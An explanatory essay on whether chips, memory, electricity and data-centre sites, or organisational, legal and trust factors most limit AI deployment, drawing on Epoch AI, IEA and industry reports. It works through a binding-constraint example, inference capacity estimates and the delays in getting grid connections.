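# What limits AI deployment most: chips, energy and data centres, or organisations, permission and trust

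## What it means for something to limit AI deployment

AI deployment means using an AI system for real tasks, as opposed to building or testing it. It has spread quickly. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

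People disagree about why AI has not spread further or taken on more of the work it could do. Some think the world lacks the chips, electricity and data centres to run all the AI that customers would pay for. Others think capable systems sit underused because organisations change slowly, nobody has authorised the systems to act, law and distrust restrict their use, or the systems still make too many mistakes. Both groups can point to real shortages and delays. Comparing their explanations requires some basic vocabulary and a test for what counts as a limit.

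### How AI systems run

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from data. Developers train it by running it on a very large set of examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called "compute". Deployment requires inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. Training and inference use much the same chips, so a company that wants to build its next model while serving its present customers has to divide its chips between the two.

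Language models read and write in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies measure and price usage in them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides inference into two stages. The model first processes all the tokens of a request together. It then writes its answer one token at a time, reading a stored record of all the earlier tokens each time. Processing speed limits the first stage, while the second depends mostly on how fast data can move between the chip and its memory, so a shortage of memory can hold back AI as much as a shortage of processors.

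The chips sit in racks. A standard rack from Nvidia, a leading chip designer, holds 72 of them, is a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry usually measures its size in electrical power. One gigawatt, or a billion watts, is roughly what the city of Seattle uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* compares to the peak demand of New York State. Data centres of every kind, including those not used for AI, took 1.5% of the world's electricity that year. The International Energy Agency's *Artificial intelligence* projects that their share will reach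 about 3% by 2030.

### Capability, adoption and diffusion

A system's capabilities are the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use it. Diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in work, rules and habits that full use requires. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat diffusion as the last of four stages that begin with invention. A law firm that buys its lawyers a drafting assistant has adopted AI. Diffusion has gone further when the firm has changed how it bills and trains its juniors, and courts have rules for machine-drafted filings.

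A capability overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people use them for. The gap alone does not show what causes it, because either a shortage of chips or slow legal review would leave capable systems underused.

It also matters whether one counts users or use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts. Those figures are old, but they show how much the two measures can differ. By contrast, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, according to reports cited in a May 2026 Epoch AI article. The same article cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers worldwide. On those figures, Meta's employees accounted for a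 little under half a percent of all tokens processed.

The kind of task also matters. AI agents take a series of actions with software tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Agents, video generation and long chains of reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than plain text, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). The agency also reports that major providers' active users tripled in a year while their revenue rose fivefold, which implies that revenue per user grew by about two-thirds. It adds that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how often and how deeply people use AI. Deployment rises both when more people use AI and when the same people give it more work, but user counts are a poor guide to the demand for chips, as token counts are to how many organisations have changed the way they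 operate.

### Binding constraints

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) applied it to poor countries whose governments faced long lists of recommended reforms but could carry out only a few. In their model, each obstacle to growth has a value, λ (lambda), which measures how much welfare would rise if a government eased that obstacle slightly, ignoring any knock-on effects on the other obstacles. If λ is zero, the obstacle does not bind. They acknowledge that knock-on effects can reverse the gain. Since most of these effects can't be worked out in advance, they recommend easing the obstacle with the largest λ, where the direct gain is most likely to outweigh them.

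The largest obstacle is not always the most binding one. In a country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing, for example, abolishing the taxes might do almost nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in.

Applied to AI, the binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would raise deployment now, while loosening the others would not. Take an insurer that receives 10,000 claims a day and wants an AI system to process them. Its compute quota covers 8,000. Its lawyers have approved the system only for certain kinds of claim, which make up 6,000 of the total. Company policy requires an employee to check every result, and the staff can check 3,000. For simplicity, suppose the staff and the computers can always work on the approved claims first. Every claim has to clear all these hurdles, so the number processed is the smallest of the figures:

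min(10,000, 8,000, 6,000, 3,000) = 3,000

The table follows the insurer as it loosens one limit after another.

| Situation | Compute covers | Approval covers | Staff can check | Claims processed | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Checking |
| Compute doubled, nothing else changed | 16,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Checking |
| Checking raised instead | 8,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | Approval |
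| Approval then widened to all claims | 8,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | Checking again |
| Checking raised once more | 8,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | Compute |

Doubling the compute at the start only adds idle capacity, yet the same compute quota, unchanged, limits the insurer in the last row. A visitor on the first day could easily misidentify the limit. The lawyers' restriction excludes 4,000 claims and the compute quota only 2,000, so managers may well complain most about the lawyers, but lifting the restriction that day would not increase the number of claims processed.

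Economists call the value of one extra unit of a limited resource its shadow price. A teaching note, *Shadow Values and Complementary Slackness*, states that a constraint that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. At the start, the capacity to check one more claim is worth one more processed claim, and extra compute is worth nothing. Compute, approval and checking are complements, meaning that a shortage of one lowers the value of the others.

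Something similar has happened to whole countries. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, point out that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without the income growth that many people expected. Ghana expanded its schools a great deal, but its income per head stagnated, while Thailand boomed despite making less progress in schooling. Part of the explanation is that years in a classroom often failed to produce skills, so the shortage of skills eased less than the schooling figures suggested. A company that buys AI licences for everyone may likewise find that many of its staff still can't use AI well. Santos and Hani argue that even a real shortage of skills can be judged only relative to the other things an economy needs to use those skills.

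The test for any proposed limit on AI deployment is therefore to imagine loosening it alone, with the other limits held fixed, and ask how much deployment would rise. Nobody can run this experiment on an economy, so the evidence has to be indirect. Where compute limits deployment, buyers should bid up its price and sellers should ration it, but some of it should sit idle where there is more than enough.

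### Where, by how much and over what period

The main limit can differ between firms, as it would between this insurer and a rival with more checkers and less compute. It also differs by sector. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills ranked as the largest barrier to their use of AI, although the same publication describes a worldwide rush to secure chips and grid connections.

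The differences between countries are larger still. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but it would be around 25% of power generation in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Electricity could therefore rule out a build-out on that scale in Britain but be manageable in China. China seems to be short of chips instead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, in Tennessee. Lack of electricity is unlikely to be the main reason. A limit on building data centres in a country doesn't automatically limit AI use there. Data crosses the globe far faster than a model composes its answer, so a British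 firm can run its AI on chips in Texas if the law and its own policies allow it. Use is still uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The main limit on AI deployment can also change over time. In April 2026, the IEA described a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, that had developed within about six months. It expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. An assessment that was correct in the summer of 2025 could have been out of date by the following spring.

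What limits AI deployment at one firm may not be what limits it worldwide. At the start, the insurer has unused compute for 5,000 claims. Suppose chips are scarce everywhere and its supplier can sell that spare capacity to someone else. If the insurer then hires more checkers, its own deployment goes up and another customer's goes down, because compute limits deployment worldwide even though the insurer has more than it needs.

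A comparison of what limits deployment "more" therefore has to state a margin, meaning how much each limit is loosened. In the last row of the table, 10% more compute adds 800 claims a day, but 50% more adds only 1,000, because checking becomes the limit again at 9,000. The comparison also has to state a time span. The insurer might train new checkers in a few months, whereas a very large data centre takes around two years to build. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging on a timeline of bottlenecks that extends to six years. One person can say that compute matters more than organisational change over the next year, and another can say the reverse about the next ten years, without the two necessarily disagreeing.

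### The five candidates

Five limits have serious advocates.

- Chips and memory: manufacturers may be unable to make enough processors and fast memory for all the inference that customers want.
- Power and sites: even with chips in hand, companies may be unable to find enough electricity, grid connections and places to build.
- Organisations: firms may lack the skills, usable data and working routines that AI needs in order to be of much use.
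- Permission, with law and trust: the people in charge may withhold the access and authority an agent needs (deciding on these is known as permissioning), and legal rules or public distrust may keep AI out of work it could do.
- Reliability: systems may fail too often, or too unpredictably, for anyone to depend on them.

Public opposition can fall under two of these headings, because neighbours who block a data centre limit the sites available, while patients can refuse to have AI diagnose them, which limits its use. The label "technical", when applied to barriers to adoption, covers reliability, security (resistance to attack and leaks) and integration (connecting a model to an organisation's other software). A chip shortage is technical in the everyday sense, but it belongs under hardware supply. A manager who blames "technical problems" for a stalled project may have all the compute it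 needs.

Some limits fit under more than one heading. The insurer's checking limit looks like an organisational problem because the company could ease it by hiring more staff. But a system that made fewer mistakes would also ease it, because the company could then safely check only a sample of the results.

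## The case that chips and memory are the limit

People who think hardware limits AI deployment mostly argue from growth rates. By the rough measures available, the work that customers send to AI systems grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to do it grows a little more than threefold. At those rates, any spare capacity would soon disappear. Agents add to the problem because they send much longer requests than chatbots do, and long requests use disproportionately more chip time. New chip and memory factories could close the gap, but they take years to build.

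Epoch AI tried to quantify this argument in May 2026. It estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce and compared the total with the number people were using or might want.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

The estimate covers one model, Kimi K2.6, running on one family of chips, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at the time the most capable model that anyone could download. It has a trillion weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Epoch counted 3.4 million of the chips at the end of 2025, enough to fill about 48,000 racks, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch required that every user receive at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

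Each stage of inference takes two kinds of time: the processors need time for arithmetic, and the memory needs time to deliver data to them. The two can overlap, so Epoch counts only the longer one:

time = max(arithmetic time, data-moving time)

Suppose one GB200 rack handles a batch of B requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the input takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. The rack must also fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, but it does this once for the whole batch, in only 0.9 milliseconds, so the arithmetic takes longer.

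Writing the answers reverses this, because the rack has to fetch the 500 gigabytes from memory again for each new token. Over 1,000 tokens, this takes 868 milliseconds, however many requests are in the batch. For each request, fetching the stored record of earlier tokens adds about half a millisecond, and the arithmetic takes about the same time. Memory is therefore the bottleneck until the batch becomes very large.

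Operators can also start reading the next batch's input while the memory is busy with the current batch's answers. With that overlap, a batch takes

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds.

A rack that served a single request at a time would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. It would produce about 109,000 with 100 requests in the batch and about 667,000 with 869, because each fetch of the weights serves more users. Beyond 869 requests the processors are fully busy, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Longer inputs lower that limit, because part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. With 25,000 tokens of input, the processors are fully busy at 130 requests.

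Epoch also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. With that included, the theoretical output for short requests was just over 600,000 tokens a second per rack.

Real systems are slower. Epoch fitted the model to 111 recorded runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share its successor's design, from a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best fit had the processors working at 65% of their rated speed and the memory at 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because the largest run used far fewer chips than a full rack.

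Together, the 48,000 racks would produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. At 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of coding agents, output falls to 6 billion tokens a second. Increasing the input to 128,000 tokens, 16 times the first figure and a length that long coding sessions easily reach, cuts output by a factor of 40, to 500 million tokens a second.

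### When demand would overtake capacity

Nobody can measure demand for tokens directly, so Epoch used proxies, including current traffic. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, and the estimate for all providers is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch concluded that the chips could have handled all of this traffic running a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests.

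The other stand-in is what software engineers would use if they all worked like the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees average about 1 million a day. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI daily. If the same share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers matched Meta's average, they would need about 0.2 billion output tokens a second, rising to 4 billion if they all spent Apple's full allowance.

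Google's traffic and the worldwide total have both grown about tenfold a year. On the supply side, total processing power grows 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times. The slower of the two governs in the long run, so Epoch uses 3.4. If capacity starts at S and demand at D, they meet after t years, where

S × 3.4^t = D × 10^t, so t = ln(S/D) ÷ ln(10/3.4).

For requests with 25,000 input tokens and the higher demand figure, S/D is 6/4 and t is 0.38 years, so demand would have overtaken capacity about four and a half months after the article's publication, in early October 2026. Other combinations of request length and demand figure give very different dates.

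| Input tokens per request | Capacity (billion output tokens a second) | Time to crossing if demand starts at 4 billion | Time to crossing if demand starts at 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 18 months | 4 years 3 months |
| 25,000 | 6 | 4½ months | 3 years 2 months |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | Already short | 10 months |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because Epoch assumed 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens for both demand figures. With longer requests, the same traffic would contain fewer output tokens, so the bottom row overstates the shortage. The top row understates it for the opposite reason.

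The chip count is also for the end of 2025, while the demand figures are from the following spring. Five more months of growth would have raised the 6 billion to about 10 billion and delayed every crossing by nearly six months, moving the October date to the spring of 2027.

Because the two growth rates are so far apart, even large errors in the starting figures would not move the crossing date much. Doubling the world's capacity overnight would delay it by less than eight months. Several corrections of about that size are plausible, some raising the capacity estimate and others lowering it. Counting the other 60% of the world's AI computing power would multiply capacity by about 2.5. But Epoch guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model, is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5's price was 7.5 times as high, and if half of that was profit, as Epoch supposes, each token cost nearly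 four times as much to produce. Developers also need chips for research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Applying all three corrections to the whole world would reduce the 6 billion to about 2 billion, which is half the higher demand figure and ten times the lower one.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

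An AI chip has three main ingredients. The first is logic, the part that calculates. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers and has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Newer generations have smaller numbers in their names, so "2-nanometre" is newer than "3-nanometre". The second ingredient is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring that carries data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board.

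The component in shortest supply has changed repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the earlier H200, and memory accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in chip-component costs between 2024 and 2025. By May 2026, all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers were reportedly offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

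Advanced logic was easier to obtain than HBM or advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker. In theory, AI chip production could have grown about eightfold this way without any new logic factories, but there were almost no other HBM buyers to outbid.

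By late 2026 wafers were short as well. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply. In December the chip designer Broadcom could not get as many wafers as it needed from TSMC, and also named optical components and circuit boards as limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. In July, techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* had still identified the division of HBM among chip designers as the main limit, since packaging was catching up. Memory is probably the strongest candidate for the scarcest part over 2026 as a whole, but the thinner evidence for the last few months points at least as much to wafers. A chip needs wafers, packaging and memory, so easing one shortage does little while the others remain.

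New supply is slow to arrive. Memory factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and their owners hesitate to expand because earlier booms ended in gluts. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's planned plants until at least late 2027. Micron's are due in 2027 and 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*.

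TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on its October earnings call that it has made an exception for 3-nanometre wafers. *TSMC Earnings Call* (Zhang, 2026), a report in Chinese that includes a transcript, lists one new factory scheduled for Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one for Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and two more for Taiwan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Its packaging capacity should grow from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). Wei told investors that "there are no shortcuts" and that a wholly new generation takes five to seven years from development to volume production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*,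 TSMC, 2026).

Even when the factories are in place, new chips take months to come into use. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and data-centre operators may then need about three more months to install it. Most of the chips that will come into use over the next six months are therefore already in production.

TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, according to *TSMC: "No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand"* (Park, 2026), a Korean report on the October call. World AI compute could triple in 2025 because AI chips were taking a larger share of TSMC's output and each new generation did more with a wafer. That share now has less and less room to grow. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, against 21% for smartphones.

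### How much room the leading developers have

The companies that make the best-known models don't use most of the world's AI chips, so they can grow faster than chip production as long as they can take capacity from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running.

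Its central estimates of what the five leading developers used at that date, published in September 2026, are:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they come to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips then running. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million chips were running, and the share rises to about half. Some of the individual figures are more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its data centres can draw, but the estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo assessing Anthropic (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their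 chips between their AI laboratories and other uses.

OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If all five developers grew that fast from a combined share of 38%, they would be using every AI chip in the world after about three years and four months.

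The leading AI developers can't take over all the world's chips, since other users will not give up all of theirs. As fewer chips are left to take over, the developers' growth will have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production speeds up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth once developers depend on new production would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips, and thinks this would be affordable only if the whole economy grew dramatically faster. Otherwise, developers could still serve more customers each year, because chips would keep improving and even constant spending would add to the number available. But they could no longer meet a surge in demand by renting chips from someone else, as Anthropic did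 in 2026 when it took over an entire data centre from xAI (now SpaceXAI) with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

### Objections and replies

The demand figures are the weakest part of the crossing calculation. The higher one assumes that about 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, which comes to $4.2 billion a day, or more than $1 trillion over a year of 250 working days. Anthropic, one of the two largest sellers, was earning at a rate of $30 billion a year at the end of March 2026. The $300 is Apple's limit for some of its engineers, and Epoch had no figure for what they actually spend. Actual traffic supports the lower figure much better, because 5 billion tokens a second contain only about 0.2 billion output tokens if requests are as long as a coding agent's. Some of that traffic may have little value. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes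 "tokenmaxxing", a craze in which technology workers compete to use the most tokens.

A defender can accept all this and still point to how fast demand is growing. Even if demand started at a twentieth of the assumed level, it would overtake supply less than three years later than estimated. Other data suggest similarly fast growth. Ojha reports in *The Compute Crunch* that traffic through OpenAI's interface for software developers rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in five months, equivalent to a ninefold rise over a year. But the argument depends on this growth continuing. If demand grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would take about a year to overtake supply, rather than four and a half months. If it grew less than 3.4-fold a year, it would never catch up. The record is too short to show which growth rate to expect.

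Better software could also remove the shortage. Epoch's supply figures are based on a fixed model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same answer from less computation. To keep pace with tenfold growth in demand, they would have to cut the chip time per token by a factor of about 2.9 every year. That seems possible. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it charged between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's launch price, although prices are only a loose guide to costs. But cheaper tokens also create demand, because people find uses for AI that were not worth paying for before. Improving efficiency probably caused part of the tenfold growth, so one can't simply subtract future efficiency gains from it. Wei made much the same argument in October, when he said that wider use of open models would lower the barriers to AI and bring TSMC more orders. He has a commercial interest in that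 view, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

A related objection is that customers can wait for smaller models to catch up. The best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But downloadable models aren't necessarily small. Kimi K2.6, the downloadable model used for the capacity estimate, has a trillion weights. Epoch expects everyday users to move to smaller and cheaper models if capacity runs short, leaving the largest for work such as coding, where a better answer justifies a high price. A chip shortage would then mainly affect companies that want agents to do long and difficult jobs, which involve the longest requests, and would barely affect someone who wants an email rewritten.

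Many AI chips do something other than run the leading language models. In mid-2025, Meta was dividing its own chips about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. If demand for language models is so strong, their developers should be able to outbid the current users of these chips, and Anthropic's deal with xAI suggests that they sometimes can. But many of the chips are committed under long contracts, and recommender systems are highly profitable. Recommender systems are also a form of deployed AI, so moving their chips to chatbots and agents changes which kind of AI people use more than it changes the total. Still, the possibility of moving chips weakens any prediction of a sudden stop, because the leading developers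 have a few years in which they can expand at other users' expense.

The most direct challenge to this case comes from Broadcom, which sells chips. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that it could "ship significantly more" but that he wasn't sure customers could put the chips to use in time. His forecast accounted for the shortage of data-centre sites. If the extra chips would have sat unused, making more would not have raised deployment, and those customers were limited by sites or electricity.

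Before committing to new factories, TSMC sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and they reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC told investors in October that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power and its customers' finances, and Park reports that the company expected 2027 to be tighter still. In Zheng (2026), *TSMC Quarterly Profit Hits Record High*, a Chinese report on the same call, Wei was less definite about the trend. He said the gap was still large, but customers kept raising their orders and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. A chip maker has an interest in talking up demand, but it would also bear much of the loss if it built factories for chips that nobody could plug in, and TSMC had raised its 2026 investment budget from at most $56 billion in January to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

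## The case that electricity and data-centre sites are the limit

A chip can't be used until it is in a finished building with electricity and cooling. For this reason, Broadcom's chief executive doubted that customers could put more chips to use in time. People who rank this limit above chips argue that a developer often can't get hundreds of megawatts delivered to one place by the time the chips arrive. They rarely mean that electricity is scarce in general. AI uses only a few percent of US power, less than air conditioning (12%) or lighting (8%), according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI.

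The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), 17% more than the year before. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The agency expects total data-centre use to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, but this would still be slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand over the period, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Data centres' share of the growth is much larger in some places. In the US, where electricity use had hardly changed between 2005 and 2023, they accounted for about half of the growth in demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

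### How a data centre gets power

The developer first needs land, usually with a large power line nearby and not too far from a city. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA. A town or county normally has to approve the use of the land.

The developer then asks the utility or grid operator for a connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes what follows. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new project attached and look for lines or equipment that would overload. The operator works out which upgrades would prevent this and gives the developer a price. If the developer accepts, there is a further study of how to make the physical connection, and the developer gets another price. The utility starts work on the upgrades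 only after both sides have signed an agreement.

American grids have mostly handled connection requests in order of arrival and charged little for them, so developers file speculative requests, or several for the same project in different places. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may disappear from the plan, and the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a new study raised an already operating wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

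In Texas, large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, were queuing for 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's highest demand ever was about 85 gigawatts. The January total was also more than seven times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, so most of the projects will probably never be built, but the grid operator still has to work out which ones are serious.

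The utility also needs equipment such as substation transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the data centre can use. The power must come from plants elsewhere on the grid or from on-site generation, usually gas. The table combines the waits reported by the IEA and Works in Progress with the typical construction time in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

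| Step | Typical time | Where the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| Grid studies, up to a signed agreement | 34 months | US power plants that signed in 2023 |
| Whole wait for a connection | 55 months | US power plants in 2023 |
| Whole wait for a connection | Up to 5 to 10 years | Many jurisdictions worldwide |
| Delivery of transformers | 2 to 3 years | Worldwide |
| Delivery of gas turbines | About 5 years | Worldwide |
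| Construction of the data centre | 12 to 18 months | Worldwide |

The two American medians are for power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue, so they only roughly indicate how long a data centre waits. The steps also overlap, since a developer can order transformers during the grid study. Still, a company can usually finish the building well before the longest of the other steps is complete.

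Other regions have the same problem. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which is about as long as a single grid connection can take in many places. Developers in the EU have proposed projects with 2.3 times the capacity already installed, and the IEA thinks overcoming energy constraints will be critical to building them. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 and has since invited applications for just 200 megawatts.

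### Why power might run out before chips do

The best-known evidence comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Asked on a podcast in late 2025 about a possible surplus of computing power, he replied that electricity was the bigger problem, and that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." He said this was his problem at the time, because "I don't have warm shells to plug into" (Redmond Magazine, 2025). A shell is an empty data-centre building with its power supply and other infrastructure in place, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*.

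By the test of loosening one limit at a time, this is strong evidence about Microsoft, because more chips would have sat unused, while more finished buildings would have let the company serve more customers. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because another company with spare space could have used the same chips. Nadella also didn't say how many chips were waiting. We can't work that out from the gap between Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold and chips running, because that gap comes from an assumed installation time.

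Chip supply can generally expand faster than electricity supply. Memory factories take at least two years to build, but getting a grid connection or a gas turbine can take five. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* therefore treats "speed-to-power", meaning how quickly a site can get electricity for its chips, as the main difference between good and bad sites.

Some forecasts for 2026 also suggest that sites were scarcer than chips. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory is enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres due to open in 2026, totalling 16 gigawatts, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. If the late projects are of average size, only 8 to 11 gigawatts would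 open on time, less than half the maximum that the memory supply would allow.

That comparison probably exaggerates the shortage of sites. Operators fill data centres gradually, so many of the year's chips go into buildings that opened earlier, and Sightline may have missed some projects. But Axios reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so hardly any of that capacity could have opened by December. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) reports that in June another firm, Currence, also expected perhaps half of the year's projects to be late.

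Some regions are short of generating capacity as well as grid connections. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest American grid, between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. Works in Progress reports both shortfalls but argues that America has the electricity and only lacks a way to deliver it. That may be right for the country as a whole, but a data centre in one of those regions could face shortages of both generation and connections. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) similarly concludes that shortages are local even where national generation is sufficient.

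### Why power might be expensive but obtainable

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

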